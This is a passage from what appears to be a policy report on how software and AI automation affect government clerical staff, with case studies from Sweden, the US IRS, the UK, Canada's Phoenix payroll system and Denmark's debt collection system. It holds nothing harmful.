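The technology has spread slowly since then. Stranz, Germundsson and colleagues (2024), in *Automatisering av ekonomiskt bistånd*, report that about 10% of municipalities use RPA for social assistance. They compared 800 cases from four municipalities, half from before the software arrived and half from after. The software took over only some of the social workers' administrative tasks, and people still had to make the individual assessments. Decisions were much less generous afterwards, but the researchers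 found no significant link between the software and the outcomes, so something else that changed over the same period may have been responsible.

### Machine learning for sorting and coding

Two agencies have used machine learning for years to turn letters and free-text descriptions into data that clerks or other software can use.

The Finnish agency Kela uses AI to sort benefit attachments, and the OECD reports that this saves an estimated 38 full-time equivalents a year, about 0.5% of Kela's roughly 8,000 employees. The AI only prepares the documents for the specialists who process the claims. Kela says it can move the freed resources to customer advice and support. It also fully automates some decisions, such as adjusting benefit rates when the law changes them, using rules taken from legislation rather than machine learning.

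The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has taken automation much further. Its annual survey of workplace injuries collects about 300,000 short descriptions, according to *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding*, a BLS paper. To count them by type, BLS needs up to six codes for each, including codes for the worker's occupation, the nature of the injury and the part of the body. Measure's *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* gives the example of a sanitation worker who slipped while mopping a gym floor and broke an arm. The codes stand for janitor, fracture, arm, fall and floor.

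Coders in state and regional offices used to assign all six types of code in the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses (SOII) by hand. The Bureau of Labor Statistics then trained software on reports that people had already coded. The bureau's *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* shows that in 2014 the software assigned 26% of occupation codes and none of the other types. By 2019 it assigned 90% of occupation codes, 94% of codes for the nature of the injury and 73% of codes for the event that caused it. The average across the six types was 85%.

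The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Note to Reviewer* describes the software as being as accurate as trained human coders, and sometimes more so. The comparison dates from 2014, when the software was new and assigned only the codes that were easiest for it to assign. A later comparison on harder codes would be better evidence.

In 2020, the automatic share fell for all six types and averaged 66%, so the share left to people more than doubled in a year, from 15% to 34%. The BLS table includes no explanation. The Covid-19 pandemic may be the cause, since software trained on earlier reports would have had no examples of the new disease. An office that had cut its coding staff to match the 2019 figures would have been badly understaffed.

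The BLS figures count codes, so they can't show how many jobs the software replaced. People continued to code what the software did not. BLS also planned an experiment to test whether seeing the software's suggestions would make coders faster or more accurate.

### Robotic process automation and AI agents

Agencies and suppliers often report the hours that RPA has saved, but auditors have seldom checked those figures. *The Municipality of Strängnäs Saves Four Million SEK a Year via Automation*, UiPath's account of another Swedish municipality, reports that RPA cut the time spent on social assistance applications by two thirds. The municipality used the time saved to meet with residents, and restructured its staff. Nine in ten employees got the position they wanted.

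Forecasts from public bodies are often more modest. Statens servicecenter provides shared administrative services to Swedish government bodies. Its report *Ökad digitalisering och automatisering* estimated that digitising and automating those services could save the agency 34 to 68 full-time equivalents.

Even less is documented about newer AI tools. In *The roll-out of artificial intelligence in public administrations* (Cunéo, Charlottin and colleagues, 2026), inspectors from three French government inspectorates drew on more than 120 interviews and found gains in writing software and managing documents. They also said that productivity gains were hard to quantify and that costs often exceeded forecasts.

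Staff at Services publics +, a national service, used AI to search documents, and the average time to reply to users fell from 19 days to three. In Plaisir, a town near Paris, an AI system that answers telephone calls cut the share of missed calls from 55% to 8%. Neither figure measures staff time. Replies can arrive sooner because they spent less time in a queue, and the missed calls in Plaisir had taken up no staff time.

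The telephone systems that Cunéo and colleagues call conversational agents answer enquiries, which is much simpler than taking a claim from receipt to decision. Nothing comparable to the Swedish audit exists yet for AI agents that handle whole cases.

### Conditions for success

The successful systems receive data that software can use, usually because someone outside the agency has put it in the right form. Swedish parents type in their own claims, and the online form rejects some errors before they submit it. Employers and banks report income directly to the Tax Agency, which fills in much of the tax return before the taxpayer sees it. The agency prefers these figures because they tend to be more accurate than taxpayers' own. BLS's data lacked fixed fields, but the agency had years of descriptions already labeled with the correct codes.

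High volume spreads the cost of programming and testing over many cases. Parental benefit involves thousands of times as many automated decisions as Trelleborg's social assistance. Several of the 13 Swedish agencies named low volumes as an obstacle to automation, along with old computer systems and a lack of resources.

Complicated law was among the main obstacles. Agencies said some rules were too complex to program or did not allow further automation. Swedish tax law, for example, requires a review of a tax decision to name the official who made it, so the Tax Agency could not automate these reviews. An agency can sometimes simplify its own procedure, as Trelleborg did with bank statements, but most changes to eligibility rules need new legislation.

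Having staff handle the cases that software can't decide also helps, because the software can then be cautious with little harm to applicants. The Social Insurance Agency's program approves clear claims and passes the rest to staff, so an applicant whose claim it can't assess waits longer but does not lose her benefit. This makes mistaken refusals less likely, though it does nothing to prevent mistaken payments. It also limits the savings, because the cases that need a person take longest.

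### Selective reporting

Much of the published record comes from organisations that want automation to look successful. In Riksrevisionen's survey, ten of the 13 agencies said that automation had saved money, and nine said it had let them reduce staff. But when the auditors asked for ten years of data on costs and staffing, they discarded the answers as too uncertain and hard to compare. The Social Insurance Agency said that automating parental benefit had paid for itself in about 18 months, but it could not produce any document to confirm this.

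Calculations of savings can disagree even when made in good faith. The Swedish government expected to save SEK 50 million a year when it transferred driving licence work to the Transport Agency in 2010. Another state agency, Statskontoret, found in 2014 that costs had risen since the transfer. The Transport Agency later adjusted for growth in the number of cases and concluded that it had met the target from 2014 onwards.

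Suppliers have a stronger motive to choose flattering figures. *Increasing customer focus through automation at the Trelleborg Municipality in Sweden*, a UiPath customer story, claims that RPA saved 79% of administrative time in social services and 95% in the labour market department. It also credits the project with a 22% fall in the cost of financial support. Trelleborg was already pushing applicants towards work before it installed the software, and fewer people claim support when jobs are easy to find, so the software may have contributed little to that fall.

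Vendors seldom publish customer stories about failed projects. A few such projects have harmed enough people to prompt official inquiries, but others end quietly after a trial. Cunéo and colleagues warn of a "graveyard of proof-of-concepts" and criticise the French government's method of evaluating digital projects for leaving out indirect costs.

International collections of good practice are selective. The OECD's *Effective use of AI in social security* chose examples that other agencies could copy, that had safeguards, and in which AI was the best technology for the problem. It found only a limited number of mature, well-documented cases. Such a collection can help an agency plan a project but not estimate the project's chance of success.

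## What earlier computerisation did to clerical jobs in government

Government offices have used electronic computers since 1951, when the US Census Bureau installed one to help compile the results of the 1950 census. Predictions about how computers would affect clerks soon followed, and several can now be compared with what happened.

### The first office computers

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics published one of the earliest forecasts in October 1958, when American organisations had installed just over a thousand medium and large computer systems. The Veterans Administration paid for most of the study because it wanted career advice for the veterans it was retraining.

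Paschell and Willis (1958), in *Automation and Employment Opportunities for Officeworkers*, expected computers to displace clerks who sorted and filed records or operated adding, billing and bookkeeping machines. They thought jobs involving judgement or contact with people were safer, such as those of secretaries, receptionists, claim clerks and complaint clerks. They also expected little change for stenographers, who took dictation in shorthand, because dictating machines had not stopped their numbers from growing. But stenographers have since almost disappeared from ordinary offices.

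The new jobs included programmers, systems analysts, console operators, tape librarians and key-punch operators, who typed data as holes in cards. Offices that already used punched cards usually kept their key-punch operators and could easily train typists to do the same work. Many employers chose programmers from among staff who knew the work, often accounts clerks, and paid to train them. The federal government, however, required a college degree or equivalent experience for all its entry-level programming jobs. Most employers preferred to train men, although women had better chances in government than in private firms.

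Paschell and Willis saw little sign of mass displacement and expected no extensive effects for several years. An organisation could spend months deciding whether to buy a computer, and more time planning the installation and training staff. Its clerks then usually kept doing the same work alongside the computer for several months, sometimes for over a year. In the long run, Paschell and Willis expected each clerk to produce more and clerical employment to grow more slowly. They also expected plenty of vacancies, since many clerks were young women who left to marry or look after children. Offices could therefore shrink without dismissing anyone.

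The BLS followed this with a case study of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. In *Impact of office automation in the Internal Revenue Service*, Riche and Alliston (1963) examined how the first stages of the changeover affected staff. The study was done too early to show how many clerks the agency would need once the computers were fully in use. The IRS processed over 170 million returns in the 1982 financial year, which would have been virtually impossible without computers, according to *Computer Technology At IRS* (1983), a report by GAO (then called the General Accounting Office), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

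Across the US economy, clerical work kept growing for decades after computers arrived.

| Year | Clerical share of US jobs | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 1 in 20 | Paschell and Willis |
| 1940 | 1 in 10 | Paschell and Willis |
| 1950 | 1 in 8 | Paschell and Willis |
| 1958 | 1 in 7 | Paschell and Willis |
| 1980 | 1 in 5 | Hunt and Hunt |

The last figure comes from Hunt and Hunt (1986), in *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*, who point out that the heavy losses some people had predicted for the 1960s never came. The clerical share rose almost steadily from 1940 to 1970 and only slightly more slowly in the 1970s. The only real fall in the number of clerks in a quarter of a century came between 1981 and 1982, during the deepest recession since the 1930s. Hunt and Hunt could not separate the effects of new office technology from those of the recession because there were no data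 on how much clerks produced or how much equipment they used.

The share has fallen since. Office and administrative support jobs made up about an eighth of US employment in May 2023, though this category leaves out cashiers and teachers' aides, whom Hunt and Hunt counted as clerical.

These figures cover banks, insurers and shops as well as government, so they can't show how many clerks public agencies shed. They do show that other employers were hiring large numbers of clerks in the 1960s, so a clerk who lost a government job then had more employers to turn to than one who loses a government job now.

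### The IRS plan to do without 24,000 workers

In 1986 the IRS began Tax Systems Modernization, a programme to replace its old computers and move from paper to electronic records. GAO's *Tax Systems Modernization* (1994) put the expected cost through 2008 at $23.3 billion, including $15.5 billion that would have gone on running the old systems anyway. In December 1993 the IRS estimated that it would no longer need about 18% of its staff, more than 24,000 workers, in their existing jobs.

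That estimate also included the effect of merging offices. The IRS planned, for example, to process paper returns at five centres instead of ten and to serve taxpayers from 23 sites instead of 70. It would have cut some of the 24,000 jobs even if its computers had stayed the same.

In 1990 the IRS promised that no permanent employee would lose a job or a grade because of modernisation. It hoped this would protect morale and win staff cooperation. Attrition alone would not create enough vacancies, so managers planned to retrain clerks for new jobs in customer service and compliance (finding and collecting unpaid tax). They expected these jobs to bring in more extra revenue than they cost. They also hired people on fixed terms for work that was due to disappear, and planned to offer early retirement and give seasonal staff less work.

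The first project to displace many people was the Automated Underreporter, which processed cases where taxpayers declared less income than employers and banks had reported paying them. Tax examiners had handled these cases partly on paper, and clerks had typed in the data for each notice. The new system calculated the tax owed and made the typing unnecessary. The IRS installed it at six service centres and ended this work at the other four, where almost 1,900 people needed new jobs.

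About 18 months after the moves began, the four centres had placed 1,602 of the 1,900 people, or 84%, largely because a two-year hiring freeze had left many posts vacant. By July 1993 an official at one centre called it "now saturated". The 1,900 were only about 8% of the 24,000 people whose jobs the IRS expected to disappear, and GAO concluded that placing the 1,900 had used up nearly all the room at those centres.

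Seasonal workers lost work in ways that a count of dismissals would not show. The promise covered those with permanent status, but it did not guarantee them as many weeks of work as before. At the three centres for which GAO gives figures, seasonal work fell from the equivalent of 3,495 full-time staff in 1992 to a projected 2,476 in 1994, a drop of 29%. IRS officials attributed the decline at one centre partly to displaced permanent staff taking over seasonal work, and partly to budget cuts and faster access to tax records. Seasonal staff whose contracts guaranteed less than six months' work a year generally did not qualify for government health insurance, so a worker who lost a few weeks could also lose cover.

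### Moving people before their jobs had gone

In November 1993 the IRS and its main union agreed on standard rules for redeployment. Vacancies would go first to volunteers, in order of seniority. The agreement made 47,317 of the 50,580 service centre employees eligible, whether or not their jobs were about to end. Congress then paid for thousands of extra compliance and customer service jobs, and existing staff took 79% of those filled by September 1995.

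GAO's *Tax Administration* (1997) criticised the timing of staff moves at the IRS. In 1994 and 1995 the IRS moved 3,054 permanent employees out of the divisions that processed tax returns, but hired 3,886 new ones into the same divisions. The returns still arrived on paper, and the software meant to read them would not be ready until 1997 at the earliest. The IRS therefore had to train the employees who moved for their new jobs and train others to do their old ones. Two IRS studies found that processing became significantly less productive in the 1995 filing season, partly for this reason.

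The union objected that GAO had not compared these rules with any other way of filling the jobs. GAO replied that such a comparison would have been highly speculative. The objection is fair regarding the size of the productivity loss, but the hiring figures alone show that the IRS moved many people too early.

GAO interviewed an unrepresentative sample of 188 redeployed employees and found that 70% were satisfied with their new jobs and 17% were dissatisfied. Supervisors rated 92% of the redeployed employees they received as at least "fully successful". But 29% of the employees who answered the question said they had needed training in basic skills such as maths, language or communication. At one service centre, people from unrelated jobs failed tests more than twice as often as those from related ones. Many clerks could learn more demanding work, but some needed much longer than their managers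 had planned for.

### How the IRS programme ended

The IRS's Document Processing System was meant to scan paper tax returns and displace several thousand people who typed in the data. Their job was much like that of the key-punch operators whom Paschell and Willis had listed among the new occupations of the computer age. The IRS cancelled the system in October 1996. Route Fifty's *800 IT staffers still face RIFs under IRS plan* (1996) reported that the agency had already reassigned nearly 100 employees who had worked on it. The 800 employees who still faced layoffs were computer staff, not data-entry clerks.

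At about the same time, in August 1996, the IRS ended its agreement to redeploy staff displaced by new technology and began planning layoffs, because Congress had cut its funding. Modernisation had not yet displaced as many staff as the IRS expected. The agency's workforce had fallen by 3%, from about 131,000 in January 1994 to 126,500 in January 1996.

By early 1997 the IRS had spent or committed over $3 billion on modernisation, according to GAO's *IRS Management* (1997). Government Executive's *Crashing Computers* (1997) reported that staff would still use keyboards to process 95% of the more than 200 million tax forms due that season. Time's *An Overtaxed IRS* reported that $1 billion of this had gone on upgrading old systems and improving customer service, but that 12 major projects had been cancelled or put on hold. The IRS began another attempt in 1998, and most of the first components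 were late and over budget, according to Government Executive's *Road to Perdition* (2004).

### The Operational Strategy in British social security

The British government published a similar plan, the Social Security Operational Strategy, in September 1982. John Major, then a junior social security minister, described it in *Mr Major's Written Parliamentary Answer on Computerisation* (1986) as a network of mainframe computers linked to terminals in every local benefit office.

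Ministers' estimates to Parliament of how many posts the system would save varied by 9,000 before most of it was running. The first, in 1982, was about 25,000, according to Hansard (1990), the official record of Parliament. Hansard (1987) records an expected saving of around 16,000 posts from 1992–93. The department revised its analysis in 1988 to allow for changes in its workload and in what the system would do, and the 1989 review of the programme put the saving at 21,000 (Hansard, 1990). The estimates may also cover different offices, since the savings table in Hansard (1989) included the Department of Employment.

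Figures for what the programme achieved are much scarcer. In December 1989 the minister Gillian Shephard said that without computerisation the department would have needed 4,000 more staff in 1989–90, at a cost of about £42 million (Hansard, 1989). That is about a fifth of the 21,000 posts, but it is an estimate of additional staff avoided and does not mean that staff numbers fell by 4,000. Computers were still arriving in local offices at the time and had reached 411 of the 451 by January 1991 (Hansard, 1991), so the full effect on staffing would have come later.

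The financial savings also came slowly. The original plan implied costs of £856 million and net savings of £1,379 million at 1987–88 prices (Hansard, 1989). Seven years in, a minister spoke only of "some small savings in administration", which the government expected to reach £150 million a year by 1995 (Hansard, 1989).

The government did not expect compulsory redundancies if staff cooperated. Much of the reduction was to come from attrition ("natural wastage" in Hansard).

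Efficiency reviews were also cutting posts in the same department, and had saved over 4,000 by November 1988, according to Hansard (1988). A year later, ministers credited computers with saving as many posts, so someone who looked only at total staff could easily have attributed both reductions to computers.

Staff numbers across government had also begun to fall before the strategy existed. In May 1982 the MP Ralph Howell asked the Prime Minister, Margaret Thatcher, why computers had not saved as many staff as departments had expected. Hansard (1982) records her reply that departments had cut their staff by 9% since her government took office in 1979, and that she was considering what to publish on the costs and savings of computers. Her government had come to power intending to shrink the Civil Service, which is enough to explain the cut without new software.

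### Why the clerical share of staff falls

The number of staff in the UK Civil Service's two most junior grades fell by 14% between 2016 and 2026, from about 158,000 to about 136,000. Their share of all staff fell faster, from 37.9% to 24.5%, because the Civil Service as a whole grew by about a third. That growth and the total of 557,000 staff in June 2026 imply that there were roughly 418,000 staff in 2016.

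If the number of junior staff had not changed, their share would still have dropped to about 27%, because the higher grades gained around 160,000 people. That growth accounts for almost 80% of the fall in the junior share. Departments took on new duties when the United Kingdom left the European Union and during the pandemic, and much of this work went to higher grades. Grade inflation also added to the growth, and Jack Worlidge of the Institute for Government named it as the major cause of the shift.

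An invented department shows how little a clerical share reveals about its cause. It starts with 10,000 staff, of whom 4,000 are clerks.

| What the department does | Clerks | All staff | Clerical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4,000 | 10,000 | 40% |
| Replaces 1,000 clerks with software | 3,000 | 9,000 | 33% |
| Transfers 1,000 clerks to a contractor | 3,000 | 9,000 | 33% |
| Cuts 1,000 clerks and lets queues grow | 3,000 | 9,000 | 33% |
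| Hires 2,000 officials for a new duty | 4,000 | 12,000 | 33% |
| Moves 1,000 clerks up a grade to do the same work | 3,000 | 10,000 | 30% |

The largest fall in the figures comes from regrading, which doesn't change anyone's work. Outsourcing also lowers the figures, as software does, although people still do the work. After the IRS cancelled its scanning system, it considered paying a contractor to handle paper returns, which could have removed thousands of typists from the federal payroll without automating their jobs.

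Total staff numbers help to separate some of these causes. If clerks' share of staff has fallen but their number has stayed the same, software is not the main reason. Telling automation from outsourcing or a budget cut also requires knowing how many cases the department handled, how long people waited and how much it paid contractors.

### Forecasts from 1982 and 2017

The spread of the microchip prompted another round of forecasts in the early 1980s. For GAO's *Advances In Automation Prompt Concern Over Increased U.S. Unemployment* (1982), auditors interviewed academics, unions, computer manufacturers and federal agencies, and reviewed over 100 publications. They found agreement that automation was displacing some people in the short run, but no agreement on whether it would raise unemployment in the long run. The BLS expected the number of US jobs to grow by up to 31% between 1978 and 1990,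 with almost as many occupations gaining jobs from automation as losing them.

GAO said the disagreement arose because nobody knew how fast employers would adopt the technology, many other things affected unemployment, and there were no good data on the net effect of automation up to then. Those reasons apply almost unchanged to forecasts about AI.

Information on the people displaced was just as limited. The only recent study GAO found covered 44 of more than 1,000 typesetters who had lost their jobs to automation in New York. Many had trouble finding work that used their skills or paid as well, even though overall employment was expected to grow.

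In 2017 the British think tank Reform forecast that technology could remove about 250,000 administrative posts from the UK public sector by 2030. At a steady rate, about 170,000 would have gone by 2026. The two junior Civil Service grades have lost about 22,000 people since 2016, from all causes. These figures cover only part of the forecast, because Reform also counted administrators in the National Health Service. Losses would also be expected to speed up, since the software of 2026 can do far more than the chatbots of 2017. But to meet the forecast, the public sector would have to cut administrative posts much faster in the next four years than the Civil Service has in the past ten.

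### Whether AI will repeat the slow shift

People who expect AI to change government jobs slowly can cite the length of earlier programmes. The Operational Strategy took almost nine years to reach its last local offices, and the IRS had achieved little after ten. The delays came from connecting systems, managing contractors and getting information off paper, not from calculating benefits or tax bills, which computers had done since the 1950s. Agencies that want to use AI still have to deal with old systems and incomplete records.

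However, some of the old causes of delay are gone. Benefit offices in the 1980s had to wait for terminals, whereas the UK government gave 20,000 civil servants Copilot for a three-month trial on computers they already had. An AI agent can also use the screens of an existing system, so an agency may not have to replace an old system before automating the work done on it. AI could therefore spread through government in much less than nine years, at least for work that doesn't depend on better records or a change in the law.

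AI can do some of the work that clerks used to move into, which is a stronger reason to doubt that history will repeat itself. The IRS retrained its clerks to answer taxpayers' questions by telephone and to pursue unpaid tax, and other offices turned accounts clerks into programmers. Generative AI can answer questions, draft letters and write code. It can also do parts of the jobs that Paschell and Willis thought safest, such as claim clerk and complaint clerk.

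Forecasters in 1982 already expected automation to affect middle managers and teachers as well as clerks, according to GAO. The higher grades of the UK Civil Service have nevertheless grown rapidly over the past decade. That growth is only a weak reason to be cautious about similar forecasts today, because the office software of 1982 could check spelling but could not interpret what a letter said. Current exposure studies disagree on whether senior officials are more or less exposed than clerks, but most find that AI could do some of the tasks of both groups.

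Past redeployment also depended on vacancies in higher grades, which AI could reduce without anyone in those grades losing a job. Suppose an office has 1,000 clerks and 500 caseworkers one grade above them, and 7% of each group leave every year. The office wants 200 fewer clerks in two years. About 135 will leave on their own, so it has to find other work for 65. If it replaces every caseworker who leaves, it will have 70 vacancies, enough for all 65 clerks if they can learn the job. If AI lets it leave half of those posts empty, it will have room for only 35 clerks. It would then have to dismiss the other 30, keep them without enough work, or wait several more months for enough clerks to leave.

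## Cases in which posts were cut before the software worked

In the mid-1990s the IRS moved clerks to new jobs because it expected scanners to take over their typing, but the scanners never worked and it had to hire other people to type. Other tax and payroll agencies have abolished posts and counted the savings before anyone knew whether the software could do the work. The best-documented case is Canada's federal payroll, where pay advisers record promotions, leave and overtime, work out what each employee is owed and correct mistakes.

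### Canada's plan to save $70 million a year

In 2009 the Canadian government set out to replace the 40-year-old system that paid its 290,000 employees and to move the pay work of 46 departments and agencies to a single centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. The whole project had a budget of 310 million Canadian dollars, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018). Half of this was for the software, Phoenix, which IBM adapted from a commercial payroll package.

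The 46 departments eliminated about 1,200 pay adviser posts. The new centre had 550 posts, 460 of them for advisers. The other 55 departments and agencies kept about 800 advisers but switched to the same software. The government expected to save about $70 million a year, starting in 2016–17, the first year Phoenix would run.

Most of the saving depended on the software. Goss Gilroy's *Lessons Learned from the Transformation of Pay Administration Initiative*, a study by a consultancy the government hired, breaks down a slightly higher target of $78.1 million. Only $10.8 million was to come from bringing the advisers together. Connecting the payroll to personnel records would save $35.3 million, and letting employees and managers enter their own data would save $17.6 million. The remaining $14.4 million would come from automated calculations and other changes in procedure.

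The number of posts at Miramichi was based on a forecast of how many employees' pay files each adviser could handle. The centre was to take on 184,000 files.

| Files per adviser | Basis | Advisers needed for 184,000 files |
|---|---|---|
| 184 | Average before the project | 1,000 |
| 200 | Forecast after the move to Miramichi | 920 |
| 400 | Forecast with Phoenix | 460 |
| 150 | Actual figure at Miramichi, July 2015 | 1,227 |

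Seven months before the launch, Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department in charge, knew that its advisers were handling fewer files than before the move. The 460 advisers could manage 150 files each, or 69,000 in total. They already had 92,000, and the department was about to send them another 92,000. It did not hire more advisers or change the forecast.

The Auditor General attributed the low figure largely to a lack of training and experience. Few of the old advisers had moved to Miramichi, so many of the people there were new to the job.

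### What the pay advisers knew

The old system already did much of the calculating. The advisers' skill was in working out what to enter and spotting when the result was wrong. But Goss Gilroy heard that some of the project's executives had dismissed concerns by saying they were only "replacing a giant calculator".

Canadian federal pay follows more than 80,000 rules, which come from over 105 collective agreements and other contracts. A new pay adviser can take several years to learn them. The work is routine in the economists' sense because every rule is written down. But the rules only work if complete information reaches the payroll on time, and it often did not.

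Phoenix worked best when staff entered a change before it took effect, but more than half of the government's pay transactions concerned events at least 60 days in the past. For example, an employee who stands in for her supervisor for six weeks is entitled to a higher rate, known as acting pay. If her manager sends the form two months later, an adviser has to find the right rule, work out what she should have received on each past payday, allow for any overtime in those weeks and enter the difference.

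Phoenix was meant to process acting pay automatically, but the project's executives postponed the function until after the launch. It was added in March 2017, but 40% of acting pay requests still needed some manual work because there were so many possible situations. By that June, about one in four outstanding requests concerned acting pay, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017).

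Advisers and administrative staff had also been doing jobs that officially belonged to managers. Phoenix required managers to enter and approve changes themselves by strict deadlines, and many did not know this until they had to do it. Fewer than half had taken the training. Departments were supposed to send new employees' details on their first day, but sent them 8 to 10 days late on average. An adviser in the same building could probably have tracked down a missing form more easily than one in another province who knew neither the employee nor the manager.

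The departing advisers had no formal way to pass on what they knew. Pay Centre staff told senators that they received only four days of training on Phoenix itself, according to the Senate Committee on National Finance's *The Pay Problem* (2018).

### A launch that was hard to postpone

In 2012 IBM estimated that Phoenix would cost $274 million to build and introduce, but the approved budget was $155 million. Rather than ask for more money, the executives in charge removed or postponed more than 100 functions, assigned fewer people to the project and shortened the gap between the two stages of the launch from seven months to two.

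The Auditor General later reviewed 111 of the 984 functions that the department had planned for the launch and found that 30 were missing. Of the other 81, a fifth had failed their tests, and nobody had retested them. The department never tried out the system as a whole. It had planned a pilot in one department but cancelled it in June 2015, because Phoenix had major defects and rescheduling the pilot would have delayed the launch.

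In October 2014, more than 700 advisers received layoff notices that took effect on 1 April 2016. Many started looking for other jobs at once, so the government was short of advisers well before Phoenix arrived, and the new centre inherited a backlog of unfinished work.

IBM told the government in the summer of 2015 that it doubted the timetable, and pressed for a launch in July and August 2016. Regan Watts of IBM told the Senate committee that managers insisted on launching by April because the advisers had already received layoff notices. IBM had reason to blame its client, but Goss Gilroy's account is similar. Withdrawing the notices would have broken negotiated layoff rules, and only the most senior officials could have sought an exception.

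In February 2016 another consultancy, Gartner, recommended starting with a few departments that had simple pay and running the old system alongside Phoenix. The executives did not consider this advice before the launch. Thirty-four departments and agencies moved to Phoenix on 24 February and the other 67 on 21 April.

Carla Qualtrough, the minister later responsible for Phoenix, told the Senate committee that the government could not have kept the old system because "we didn't have people to run the system". Jean Goulet of the Auditor General's office said that going back might have been possible for a while, since the old system was still paying the second group of departments until April, but that the office had not checked.

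### Pay errors, rehiring and cost

Outstanding pay requests at Miramichi rose from 95,600 just before the launch to 494,500 in June 2017. About 30% of employees had a pay error in April 2016, and 51% had one a year later. By June 2017 the government owed $228 million to 51,000 employees it had underpaid, and 59,000 others owed it $295 million.

A union president described one of these cases to the senators. A woman who came back from five months of disability leave received no pay for two months and irregular amounts for the next eight, while the government repeatedly asked her to return overpayments.

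The government opened satellite offices and began hiring. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, an official told a parliamentary committee that the 700 or more lost staff "would have been a game changer". By about 2019 the Pay Centre and its regional offices had over 1,500 employees, according to the Government of Canada's *Update on Phoenix stabilization planning, investments and employee support*. That is more than the 1,200 adviser posts the project had removed, though some of the 1,500 may not have been advisers. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Phoenix* (2021) puts the whole compensation workforce, including call centre staff, at over 2,300, four times its size in 2016.

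Alex Benay, a senior official in the department, said in June 2025 that fixing the payroll problems had cost more than $5 billion, according to CFJC Today's *Top public servants unanimously opposed 'big bang' pay switchover for public service* (2025). The project was supposed to save $70 million a year, so it would have needed over 70 years of savings to cover that. The Pay Centre and its advisers alone cost $318.4 million in 2025–26, according to the Government of Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* (2025). That is more than four times the promised annual savings, though some of it is the ordinary cost of running a payroll.

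In September 2025 the backlog still stood at over 233,000 transactions affecting more than 133,000 employees, and two thirds of the transactions were over a year old, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026). The department counted about 186,000 transactions beyond the service standard that month. The auditors included some transactions and waiting time that the department leaves out, such as time it spends waiting for other departments to correct documents.

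The auditors report that 29% of employees had an error in their basic or acting pay in 2024–25, while Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026) gives an average accuracy of 98.4% at the end of 2025. These figures can both be true, because if 1.6% of payments were wrong and the errors fell at random, about a third of employees would have at least one error in a year with 26 paydays.

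In the month to 25 March 2026, ten years after the launch, the centre processed 79,000 transactions manually and 25,000 automatically. Job cuts elsewhere in government now add to its work, because its staff have to settle the pay of everyone who leaves. HR Reporter's *Feds extend 800 term contracts to brace for wave of public service exits* reports that the department extended the contracts of 750 to 800 temporary Pay Centre staff to the end of December 2026 for this reason.

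### How much of the failure came from losing staff

Phoenix would have caused serious trouble even if every adviser had stayed. It could not automatically apply the shift rules that cover nurses, coast guard crews and prison officers, who make up almost a tenth of federal employees. Entering some kinds of data while Phoenix was calculating pay caused errors, so the department locked advisers out of parts of the system for about five of every ten working days. The 51% error rate covers all departments, including those that had kept their advisers.

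Centralisation was also failing before Phoenix was launched. Outstanding requests at Miramichi rose from 41,800 to 95,600 in the year before the launch, when the centre was still using the old software. Some of that increase came from the extra files that departments were sending, but those files do not explain why the number of files per adviser fell from 184 to 150.

Two employers that used Phoenix with different staffing offer a rough comparison. Statistics Canada kept its advisers, and about 20% of its 7,500 employees had a pay problem. Correctional Service Canada, which runs federal prisons, laid off all of its advisers, and more than two thirds of its employees received incorrect pay. The advisers do not account for the whole difference, because prison officers work shifts, which Phoenix handled badly, and Statistics Canada kept its older pay system for temporary census workers. Still,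 Statistics Canada officials said that their advisers' knowledge of payroll had helped the agency, which had 11 collective agreements to deal with, adapt.

Arianne Reza, the department's most senior official, told MPs in May 2026 that the government had underestimated the difficulty of changing the software and the organisation at once. Her explanation fits the evidence better than blaming either change alone. Each software fault created work that only experienced staff could do, and the project had just removed most of them. With 1,200 experienced advisers, the government would probably have had many of the same errors but corrected them much sooner.

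### Debt collection in Denmark

SKAT, the Danish tax authority, also collected debts to the state such as fines and television licence fees. In 2006 it began work on a single collection system called EFI, one of six linked computer projects. By June 2014 the six had cost about 1.5 billion Danish kroner, almost three times the amount originally planned, and were up to five years late. These figures come from *Report on SKAT’s (the Danish customs and tax administration) system modernization project* (2015) by Rigsrevisionen, Denmark's national audit office.

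SKAT, the Danish tax authority, expected the six projects to save 905 full-time equivalents, including 315 from EFI, its debt collection system. Its workforce shrank while the systems were late, but by the end of 2014 the projects had saved only 190 full-time equivalents. SKAT could not show that the completed systems had produced the promised savings, because it had measured the results of only two of the five projects it had fully launched, and Rigsrevisionen, the national audit office, considered only one of those measurements satisfactory.

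The first part of EFI went live in September 2013. SKAT had listed errors to correct before the launch, but it had not worked out how many people it would need, or for how long, to do by hand what the system could not yet do. It also knew that some old debts were recorded with the wrong limitation period, the time after which the state can no longer collect them. EFI would import those mistakes. After the launch, faults kept two of the other new systems from sending data to EFI.

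In September 2014 SKAT moved 80% of its collection resources to solving these problems until the end of the year, according to Rigsrevisionen's *Report on SKAT’s management of arrears* (2014). SKAT had 1,200 staff years for collection, so the repair work took the equivalent of 960 full-time employees, three times as many as EFI was supposed to save, and left about 240 to collect debts.

The Danish government shut down collection through EFI in 2015 after serious errors, including unlawful collection. Rigsrevisionen's *The development of a new tax recovery system (PSRM)* (2019) puts the public's unpaid debts at about 118 billion kroner by the end of 2018. The total had grown steadily since the shutdown, though EFI did not cause all of it, since some debtors would never have paid. The replacement was also late, and by August 2019 only 47 of about 800 public bodies had begun using it, some only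 in part.

Faulty software and data caused more of the harm in Denmark than in Canada. Extra collectors could not have made EFI apply the right deadlines, but they could have checked individual debts by hand and kept some collection going. The evidence on staffing is also weaker than in Canada, because the audits do not compare offices that lost collectors with offices that kept them.

### Telephone staff at the UK tax authority

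The British case comes closer to showing what happens when a government cuts staff early but the software does not break down. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) reduced its personal tax staff from about 26,000 to 15,000 between 2010–11 and 2014–15. It expected that fewer people would need to speak to an official because of automated telephone services and paperless tax returns. The National Audit Office examined the results in *The quality of service for personal taxpayers* (2016).

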